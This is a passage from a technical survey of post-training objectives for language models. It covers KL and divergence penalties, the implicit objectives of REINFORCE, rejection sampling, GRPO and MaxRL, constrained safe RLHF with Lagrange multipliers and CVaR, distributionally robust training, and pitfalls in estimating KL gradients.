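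The choice of divergence also seems to have its own effect. On Spider, α-divergences progressively closer to forward KL scored 80.1%, 82.5% and 83.6%, and forward KL itself scored 85.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to reverse KL driving the policy toward a single solution. That explanation fails at the optimum for a policy that can represent any distribution, because with right-or-wrong rewards both KL penalties keep the relative probabilities of correct answers the same as in the reference policy.

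The gradients suggest a better explanation. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, converted to probabilities with a softmax, and has drifted until it almost always answers B and gives C a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, the forward KL penalty pushes C's score up at a rate of $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)-\pi(C))\approx0.019$. The rate under reverse KL is only about 0.0000013, because the gradient is multiplied by C's current probability. Both objectives would improve if C became more likely again, but under reverse KL that could take thousands of times longer.

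*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a result of this kind for exact gradients and a policy that can represent any distribution. For the policy to come within ε of the best reward, the strength of the KL penalty must be of order ε. A penalty this weak pulls the policy back significantly only after the probability of optimal responses has fallen exponentially. The failure can therefore occur without noisy sampling or limited capacity.

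The chi-squared and JS gradients are also multiplied by the response's current probability, so they are slow to restore an answer that the policy has almost stopped giving. DPH-RL partly avoids this problem by not applying the reward on prompts where it uses the JS loss. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) found that accuracy eventually collapsed in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO and either a KL or a JS penalty. The paper also proves that, under either penalty, the optimum concentrates on a single strategy if that strategy's effective reward exceeds the next best by enough relative to β. The theorem doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards, where the slow gradients are the more likely cause of collapse.

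## Recovering the objective of rejection sampling and GRPO

Some popular methods for training on right-or-wrong rewards are given only as an update rule, so to find their objective we look for a function whose gradient is the average update. In these methods, the developer samples answers, assigns each a number called its *advantage*, and moves the network's parameters along the average of the advantage times $\nabla\log\pi(y)$.

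### From advantages to an objective

REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers 0. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest. If a fraction $t$ of the answers is correct, averaging over only the correct ones is equivalent to giving each an advantage of $1/t$.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, the mean is the pass rate $t$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, so a correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$ and a wrong answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$.

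Write $a$ for the advantage of a correct answer and $b$ for that of a wrong one. The average update is

$$a\sum_{\text{correct}}\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)+b\sum_{\text{wrong}}\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=a\,\nabla t+b\,\nabla(1-t)=(a-b)\,\nabla t.$$

This is the gradient of $h(t)$ for any function with $h'(t)=a-b$:

| Rule | $h'(t)=a-b$ | $h(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $1$ | $t$ |
| Rejection sampling | $1/t$ | $\log t$ |
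| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt t$ |

Davis and Recht (2025) derived these objectives in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reached the same one for GRPO in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Over many prompts, each rule performs gradient ascent on the average of $h(t)$. The gap $a-b$ depends on the policy only through $t$, so we can always integrate it, and the update is always the gradient of some objective. A developer who wants some other $h$ can also work backward and choose advantages whose gap is $h'(t)$.

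The result requires fresh samples from the current model at every step, and it leaves out PPO-style clipping and any penalty. If a developer instead samples once and fine-tunes on the correct answers until the model reproduces them, the developer gets the filtered model. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that this imitation exactly solves a different problem, which is to find the largest improvement within a data-determined limit on the chi-squared divergence from the old policy. For a single right-or-wrong answer, the divergence is $(1-t)/t$, which is also the relative gain in the pass rate. Exact imitation of successes therefore cannot lower the success rate, even over many steps. It can still lower the average reward when "success" is only a stand-in for reward, as it did for the agent that learned to gamble.

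### Finite groups

With $M$ sampled answers, rejection sampling makes an update only if at least one answer is correct, which happens with probability $1-(1-t)^M$. Hence

$$h_M'(t)=\frac{1-(1-t)^M}{t},\qquad h_M(t)=\log t+\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M\Big)+\sum_{r>M}\frac{(1-t)^r}{r}.$$

The last sum vanishes as $M$ grows, but for finite $M$ the derivative never exceeds $M$, whereas the derivative of the logarithm is unbounded. Davis and Recht note that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has appeared would optimize the logarithm exactly. This could take very long on a prompt that the model almost never solves.

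GRPO makes no update when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because the rewards have no spread. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore treats the arcsine as the objective for an infinitely large group, which GRPO with finite groups only estimates. Averaging over the possible groups of $M$ answers gives a derivative that starts at $\sqrt{M-1}$ when $t$ is near 0. For groups of two or three, this derivative is the same at every pass rate, so GRPO maximizes the plain pass rate, like REINFORCE. The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero also moves $h$ toward the plain pass rate.

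| $h'$ at a pass rate of | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 answers | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, unlimited group | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Drawing more answers thus changes the objective of rejection sampling and GRPO. For REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

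### An adversary who weights the prompts

Each entry in the table is the weight that training gives to a prompt with that pass rate. Convex duality explains where the weights come from. A concave curve is the lower envelope of its tangents, and for the logarithm this means

$$\log t=\min_{w>0}\,\big(wt-1-\log w\big).$$

Setting the derivative $t-1/w$ to zero gives $w=1/t$. Averaged over prompts, the objective of rejection sampling becomes a game in which the developer maximizes a weighted pass rate and an imagined adversary chooses the weight of each prompt. Lowering a weight reduces $wt$ but raises $-\log w$, so the adversary does best with a large weight where the model usually fails and a small one where it usually succeeds. This adversary changes the importance of prompts, whereas the adversary of the KL penalty changed the rewards of responses. A concave $h$ therefore makes the objective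 risk-averse about which prompt will arrive, while ordinary RLHF is risk-neutral about it.

To measure this caution, we can compute certainty equivalents for two equally common prompts with different pass rates:

| Pass rates of the two prompts | REINFORCE | Logarithm | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.61 and 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

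GRPO's $h$ is concave below a pass rate of one half, so uneven pass rates among hard prompts lower the objective. Above one half, $h$ is convex, so unevenness raises the objective, and the dual form is a maximum over weights that puts extra weight on prompts that already have higher pass rates.

The difference matters when a network's limited capacity forces a tradeoff between prompts. Suppose a network can reach pass rates of 95% and 10% on two prompts, or 70% and 30%. REINFORCE's objective favors the first pair, which averages 52.5% against 50% for the second. The logarithm favors the second pair, with certainty equivalents of 31% and 46%. GRPO favors the first pair by a wider margin than REINFORCE does, with certainty equivalents of 55% and 50%.

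Easy prompts don't necessarily dominate GRPO training, despite their weight of 3.3 at a pass rate of 0.9, because their pass rates are harder to move. If each prompt's log-odds of success were a separate parameter, training would raise it at the rate $t(1-t)\,h'(t)$. At pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, this rate is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for REINFORCE, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for GRPO, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the logarithm.

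Some developers multiply GRPO's advantages by one minus the pass rate, to spend less effort on easy prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the objective is then $\arcsin\sqrt t+\sqrt{t(1-t)}$. Its weights at pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 3, 1 and 0.33. This objective is concave throughout, so it no longer favors uneven pass rates across prompts.

### Is the logarithm the right choice?

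Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to the plain pass rate. With a single prompt, every increasing $h$ ranks policies in the same order. With many prompts and an expressive enough model, every $h$ has the same optimum, a pass rate of 1 on every prompt. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between two standard classification losses, which give similar classifiers when data are plentiful, and they expect the best $h$ to depend on the task.

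Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for the logarithm. If a problem has one correct final answer, the pass rate is the probability that the model gives to that answer, and maximizing its logarithm is what supervised learning would do. They expand the logarithm as

$$\log t=-(1-t)-\frac{(1-t)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-t)^3}{3}-\cdots$$

The first term is the pass rate minus 1, so they describe ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. Since $(1-t)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, the later terms reward solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Their method, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With $N$ answers per prompt, MaxRL's average update is exactly the gradient of the first $N-1$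 terms.

Davis and Recht accept the likelihood argument only when a prompt has a single correct answer. When many programs or routes would be correct, they find no clear justification for the logarithm.

Objectives with the same optimum can also take very different amounts of time to train. For a single prompt with adjustable log-odds and a starting pass rate of 0.1%, following the exact gradient at the same learning rate raises the pass rate to 50% in about 1,013 units of time if the objective is the plain pass rate, 63 if it is the arcsine and 8 if it is the logarithm.

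Tajwar and colleagues' first experiment has nearly this form. They trained an image classifier on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and rewarded it for sampling the correct class. Here the exact logarithm is available as the usual supervised loss. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with very many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to supervised training as the number of samples grew. In a similar test, *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) found that GRPO did better than REINFORCE but stayed visibly farther from supervised training than a method designed to approximate supervised training.

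The other experiments had no exact likelihood for MaxRL to match. In one, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from a million different examples. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO, a low-noise form of REINFORCE, did with 128. It also did better with 16 attempts than GRPO did with 128.

In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter language model was trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO also lost much of the original model's ability to solve a problem given many attempts, whereas the model trained with MaxRL exceeded the original on this measure for much of training.

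The largest test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. In 7 of 8 comparisons, it was more likely than both GRPO and the original model to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to solve the same share of problems.

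Tajwar and colleagues suggest that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts may contribute to its loss of coverage. The weighting can't be the whole explanation, because RLOO has constant weights and also drove pass rates toward 0 and 1.

Several results suggest that the logarithm is not the best objective in general. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) studies the weights $t^{-\gamma}$, which give the plain pass rate at γ = 0 and the logarithm at γ = 1, and argues on theoretical grounds that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, the prompts and the noise. If one of 16 answers is correct, REINFORCE multiplies that answer's gradient by 1/16, while rejection sampling applies it in full. Rejection sampling's updates are therefore noisier, because a single lucky answer moves the model as far as the average of 16 correct ones would. *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference between MaxRL's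 normalization and GRPO's, though only from early runs that were not a controlled comparison.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many sets of advantages on competitive programming, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their "GRPO" subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so its $h$ is the plain pass rate. Multiplying its advantages by $1-t$ gives $h(t)=t-t^2/2$, which is half the chance of success within two attempts. The scores below are percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

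| | $h(t)$ | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 100 attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $t$ | 29.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Mean-only GRPO | $t$ | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Mean-only GRPO × (1 − t) | $t-t^2/2$ | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |

The extra weight on hard prompts helped the smaller model but not the larger one. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that the training didn't cover, the larger model's single-attempt accuracy was 41.2% with the extra weight and 58.4% without it. These results support Davis and Recht's expectation that the best $h$ varies.

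The first two rows have the same objective, yet their scores differ by eight points, more than the gap between the two objectives, so $h$ cannot explain every difference in score. Subtracting the mean reduces the noise in the update and changes its average only by a constant factor. Step size is another confounder, because Decugis and colleagues measured gradients 2.8 times larger for MaxRL than for mean-only GRPO. A comparison at equal learning rates may therefore partly measure step size.

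### GRPO with its penalty

Davis and Recht's result that the objectives share an optimum assumes no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the usual reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{h'(t)/\beta}$, where $t$ is the optimal policy's pass rate. The choice of $h$ therefore matters even for a model that can represent any policy. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, with β = 0.1, the optimal pass rate is 2% if $h$ is the plain pass rate and 69% if $h$ is its logarithm.

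GRPO as originally published does include a penalty, though a different one from RLHF's. For each sampled answer it subtracts β times

$$\rho-\log\rho-1,\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The average of this expression under the policy is the reverse KL divergence. But the program differentiates it with the sampled answers held fixed, and the average gradient is then

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla(\rho-\log\rho)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

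which is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point this out and say it is unclear whether the designers intended it. (They call this divergence "reverse".)

They treat the reward and the reference model as two sets of preferences that training has to combine. RLHF combines them by its exponential tilt, a rule that statisticians call logarithmic pooling. GRPO comes to rest at a policy that satisfies

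$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A(y)$ is the expected advantage of the answer. In large groups $A(y)=(r(y)-\bar r)/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. This is the forward KL optimum from the previous section with a penalty strength of βσ. As the policy's rewards become more uniform, σ falls and the penalty weakens. Doubling all rewards has no effect, whereas in RLHF it is equivalent to halving β.

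For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the full objective is therefore $2\arcsin\sqrt t-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. If the reference model's pass rate is $\mu_0$, training comes to rest at

$$t=\frac{1+2\beta^2\mu_0+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2\mu_0(1-\mu_0)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

This is at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for every positive $\mu_0$, however small. At β = 0.1 the pass rates are:

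| Reference pass rate | RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.2% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 91.1% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 95.2% | 99.8% |

The optimum of RLHF's objective leaves the hardest problem unsolved, unlike the optimum of GRPO's. But GRPO training may not reach its optimum, because only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 answers to that problem contains a correct one, and the other groups provide no training signal for it.

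With graded rewards, the size of the group affects how far training trusts an extreme score. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the size of the reward gap, so only the order of the rewards counts. For the four-response example with proxy rewards and β = 1, the formula gives:

| | Probability of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 23% | 0.56 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 10% | 0.61 |
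| GRPO, large groups | 50% | 0.28 |

A developer who enlarges the groups to reduce noise would thus also make the policy much more likely to give the overrated response.

Vojnovic and Yun also find that two changes to GRPO together make it combine preferences as RLHF does. The first multiplies each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, which restores the reverse KL divergence. The second leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which restores the ordinary reward. With only the first change, there can be more than one optimal policy, even for a question with two possible answers.

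## Reading constraints and worst-case training through their multipliers

A developer who wants a helpful model that rarely does harm can train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, then maximizes average helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. The method sets a limit, but each training step needs a rate of exchange between the two scores, which duality supplies.

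### The price of harm

Let $c(x,y)$ be the harm score and τ the limit on its average. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\tau.$$

Imagine an adversary who charges the developer λ ≥ 0 for each unit of average harm above the limit and refunds λ for each unit below it. The result is the *Lagrangian*,

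$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\tau.$$

If a policy's average harm exceeds the limit, the adversary can make the penalized objective arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the adversary does best with λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. The game is therefore equivalent to the constrained problem. If some policy has average harm strictly below the limit, the adversary can move first without changing the value of the game.

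Once λ is fixed, the developer faces ordinary RLHF with the hidden reward $r-\lambda c$. We already know the best value, so the adversary has to minimize

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\big]+\lambda\tau$$

over a single number. The derivative is τ minus the average harm of the best policy at price λ, so the price rises until that policy meets the limit. The second derivative is the average variance of harm under that policy, divided by β. It is never negative, so $D$ is convex. The minimizing λ is also the marginal cost of safety: tightening the limit by a small amount lowers the best objective by λ times that amount.

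The constrained problem and its penalized version have the same optimum, but they rank other policies differently. Even at the optimal multiplier, a policy that violates the constraint can have a higher penalized objective than one that satisfies it.

### Two responses

Suppose that B and D are the only possible responses, with their usual reference odds of 30 to 1 and proxy rewards of 1 and 4. D has a harm score of 1 and B has 0, so the limit applies to D's probability. If the limit binds, the tilting formula gives

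$$\lambda=3-\beta\log\frac{30\,\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

At β = 0.5, the best policy without a limit answers D 93% of the time. Tightening the limit gives:

| Limit on D's probability | λ | Hidden reward of D | Best objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 2.32 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 2.70 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 1% | 3.60 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 4.75 | −0.75 | 0.99 |

At a limit of 10%, D's hidden reward is still higher than B's, and D is rare only because its reference probability is low. Each further tenfold reduction in the limit adds about 1.15 to the multiplier. A limit of zero would need an infinite multiplier, because no policy can have less than zero harm.

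Without the KL penalty, the multiplier λ would be 3 at every limit between 0 and 1. Every mixture of B and D would tie at that value, so knowing λ would not determine the policy.

### Finding the price before training

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the multiplier λ and updating the model during training. This takes a lot of compute and may not converge. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) find λ before training the model. They sample responses from the reference model, score them for helpfulness and safety, and minimize $D$ on the stored scores. They then train the model once on the combined reward. $D$ has one variable for each constraint.

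The method's constraint requires safety to improve over the reference model by a chosen amount. Unlike an absolute limit, this requirement doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores. A second version needs no separate scoring models. It trains one DPO model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons, and combines their implicit rewards.

To test the first version, Huang and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They computed multipliers for eight safety margins and trained a model with each one. The offline calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well, and the models nearly met their constraints. Rare responses are a weakness, as with any soft value estimated from samples. If the reference model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, 88% of batches of 128 will contain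 no harmful response.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* adds an explicit guarantee for rewards fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. The constraint is a minimum average reward on a second criterion. If the fitted reward for that criterion is off by at most $\varepsilon_2$ on every response, then after $T$ steps of gradient descent on λ, the policy's true average reward on it falls below the minimum by at most $\varepsilon_2$ plus a term proportional to $1/T$. A stricter variant raises the required minimum by $\varepsilon_2$ and finds λ by bisection, so the policy's true average reward meets the original minimum whenever the error bound holds.

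The algorithm needs a range in which to search for λ. If a known policy satisfies the constraint with some slack, λ is at most the drop in the objective from the unconstrained optimum to that policy, divided by the slack. In the two-response example with a limit of 10%, "always B" has a slack of 0.1 and an objective 1.34 below the unconstrained optimum, so λ is at most about 13. The actual value is 2.40.

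The guarantee assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in known features, that the comparisons determine all the coefficients, and that the reference model can produce every response. The algorithm must also compute averages exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidates but not for free text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the constrained problem may not be convex with a real network.

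The paper's experiment used about 74,000 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The policy chose between the two responses in each pair and was trained to maximize safety while achieving 70% of the possible gain in helpfulness. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.239 to 0.0006, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The constraint also held on test data. But the same fitted rewards were used to train and evaluate the policy, so these figures show only that the optimization worked. The error bound also grows exponentially with the norm of the reward coefficients, which reached about 116 in the experiment, so the general bound is useless there.

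### A limit on the average is risk-neutral

The hidden reward $r-\lambda c$ is linear in harm. A model that causes 1 unit of harm in every conversation has the same average harm as one that causes 1,000 units in one conversation out of a thousand and none in the others. If their average rewards and KL divergences are also equal, Safe RLHF scores them equally.

A limit on the average harm score protects even less when scores can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call a response safe if its score is zero or less. If a model's responses to two prompts score −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, the starting model met the limit on average while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and training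 with the average limit didn't make it safer. Peng and colleagues instead penalize $\max(c,0)$, where $c$ is the harm score, so that very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. For any fixed multiplier, however, this penalty still treats one severe harm the same as many mild ones with the same total score.

More certainty about the average does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) provides a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model's average harm is within the limit, but this guarantee does not constrain how that harm is distributed.

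A limit on the worst tail does distinguish the two models. The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level ε is the average harm in the worst fraction ε of cases. At ε = 1%, it is 1 for the model with constant mild harm and 100 for the other. It also has a dual form,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(c)=\min_t\Big[t+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\max(c-t,0)\Big],$$

where the best $t$ is the harm level at which the tail begins. With a limit on CVaR, the hidden reward is therefore $r-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\max(c-t,0)$. Harm below $t$ costs nothing, while harm above it costs $1/\varepsilon$ times as much per unit as it would under an average limit with the same λ.

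Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, tested tail limits on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They compare the model's harm scores with the reference model's at each quantile and require the weighted total improvement to reach a minimum. The weights determine how the constraint treats risk. Equal weights emphasize the average, and putting all the weight on the highest quantiles gives CVaR.

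With CVaR weights, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The CVaR-trained model was somewhat less helpful than the Safe RLHF model and had higher average harm, but it had less harm in the tail, as expected from an objective that targets the tail. These safety and harm results come from the same harm model used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR model's response in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

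The quantile constraint counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. With equal weights, a model could therefore satisfy it by making safe responses even safer while its worst responses got worse.

### Training against the worst reweighting of the data

CVaR is also the highest average harm that an adversary can produce by reweighting the cases, if no case's weight may grow by a factor of more than $1/\varepsilon$. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) applies this idea to training examples. A developer who expects users to differ from the training data minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting near the original distribution $P$. With a KL budget δ, the worst-case loss is

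$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\delta.$$

This has the same form as the problem with a limit on harm, except that the adversary now chooses the distribution. Attaching a price ν to the budget leaves the adversary with a KL-penalized problem whose best value is the soft value of the loss. Hence

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\nu>0}\Big[\nu\delta+\nu\log\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{\ell/\nu}\Big],\qquad Q(i)\propto P(i)\,e^{\ell_i/\nu}.$$

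A search over one number replaces a search over all reweightings, and each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. (Earlier, the same formula gave a pessimistic value for a single response's uncertain reward.)

The weights depend on the size of the loss, not its cause. Suppose that 90% of examples are easy and have a loss of 0.1, 9% are hard but useful and have a loss of 1, and 1% are mislabeled and have a loss of 5. With a budget of 0.154, ν is 2. The hard examples' share of the total weight rises from 9% to 12%, while the mislabeled examples' share rises from 1% to 10%. Unanswerable questions get extra weight for the same reason, and they keep it because training cannot reduce their loss.

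A developer who worries more about bad labels can reverse the sign and minimize $-\nu\log\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{-\ell/\nu}$, which favors low-loss examples. At ν = 2, the mislabeled examples' share falls to 0.1%, but the hard examples' share also falls, to 6%, because both formulas reweight examples only by their loss.

### Experiments with robust training

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let the adversary reweight segments of the model's own responses. A segment has a high loss when it turns out worse than expected, so training concentrates on apparent mistakes. Their baseline, RTO, is PPO with added token-level rewards from a DPO-trained model. They also tried a chi-squared budget, which makes the robust loss equal to the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The first four rows below are for Llama3-8B trained on mathematics,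 and the last three are for Qwen3-8B trained on code.

| Accuracy (%) | Supervised fine-tuning | RTO | Robust, KL | Robust, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval | 84.8 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| MBPP | 69.4 | 60.6 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
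| LiveCodeBench | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

The robust versions usually beat RTO, but this is only weak evidence that they are robust to changed data. In mathematics, both gained most on GSM8K, the benchmark closest to the training data. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, supervised fine-tuning did about as well, so the gains there may reflect a weak baseline. Each result comes from a single training run.

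Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the same idea to a simpler online method that fits differences in reward by regression on responses sampled from the current policy. A KL budget amounts to reweighting the examples. With linear rewards and good coverage, they prove that the squared error in the policy's parameters shrinks as $1/n$ with $n$ examples, the same rate as without robustness. Earlier analyses of robust DPO had proved only a $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Their method outperformed robust and ordinary baselines when the mixture of preferences changed between training and testing.

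### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

An adversary can also change the rewards directly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that guarding against the lowest possible reward is then too cautious. If the errors on a prompt have a total size of at most δ, the adversary does most damage by cutting the reward of the policy's most likely response. The worst-case value is

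$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\delta\max_y\pi(y).$$

The second term penalizes concentration on any response, however highly the proxy ranks it. Regret compares the policy with the best alternative under the same changed rewards. The adversary now raises the reward of a response that the policy neglects, and the worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_y\big[r(y)-\delta\,\pi(y)\big]-\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y).$$

Minimizing this spreads probability only across responses with high enough proxy rewards. The paper proves that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret criterion gives at least as much true reward as the value criterion.

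In the four-response example, the proxy ranks D wrongly. With δ = 4, the value criterion splits the probability equally among B, C and D, for a true reward of 0.67. The regret criterion still puts all the probability on D, for a true reward of 0, and starts giving other responses some probability only when δ reaches 6. If D really were worth 4, the true reward would be 2 under the value criterion and 4 under the regret criterion.

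The training algorithm adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards for responses that score well but have little probability. The size of the allowed error grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a second reward model judged the results. The table gives the highest improvement each method reached during training, based on five runs:

| Method | Peak improvement | Proxy improvement at that point |
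|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case value did worse than no robustness, as the argument predicts. The advantage over GRPO depends on details, since the simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one response and keeps the error size fixed, did worse than GRPO. The researchers also tuned their method's settings with the stronger reward model. The proxy agreed with the judge on 85.7% of pairs, so its ranking was mostly right, which is the situation that favors regret.

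## Checking whether the trained model follows the derived objective

A developer can use samples alone to test whether a trained model has reached its derived target. At the target, the penalized reward $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, as derived earlier. If it varies widely between sampled responses, the model is not at the target. The developer can then look for the cause, starting with the program's gradient, because a wrong gradient changes the optimum itself. The next things to check are the limits of the network, the noise in training and when training stopped.

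### Gradients that don't match the penalty

No program can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the KL divergence from samples. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the two common estimators are K1, which is $-\log\rho$, and K3, which is the expression $\rho-1-\log\rho$ from GRPO's penalty. Both average to the reverse KL divergence, and K3 is usually less noisy. But changing the policy changes both the estimator $K$ and the responses that get sampled, so the gradient has two parts:

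$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[K]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla K\big].$$

Subtracting the estimate from the reward computes only the first part of the gradient, and adding it to the loss computes only the second. For K1 the second part averages to zero, so K1 works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss. K3 needs both parts. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found such errors in open-source libraries and in published pseudocode. They also show that half the squared log-ratio, a biased estimate of the divergence, has the correct gradient when used in the loss.

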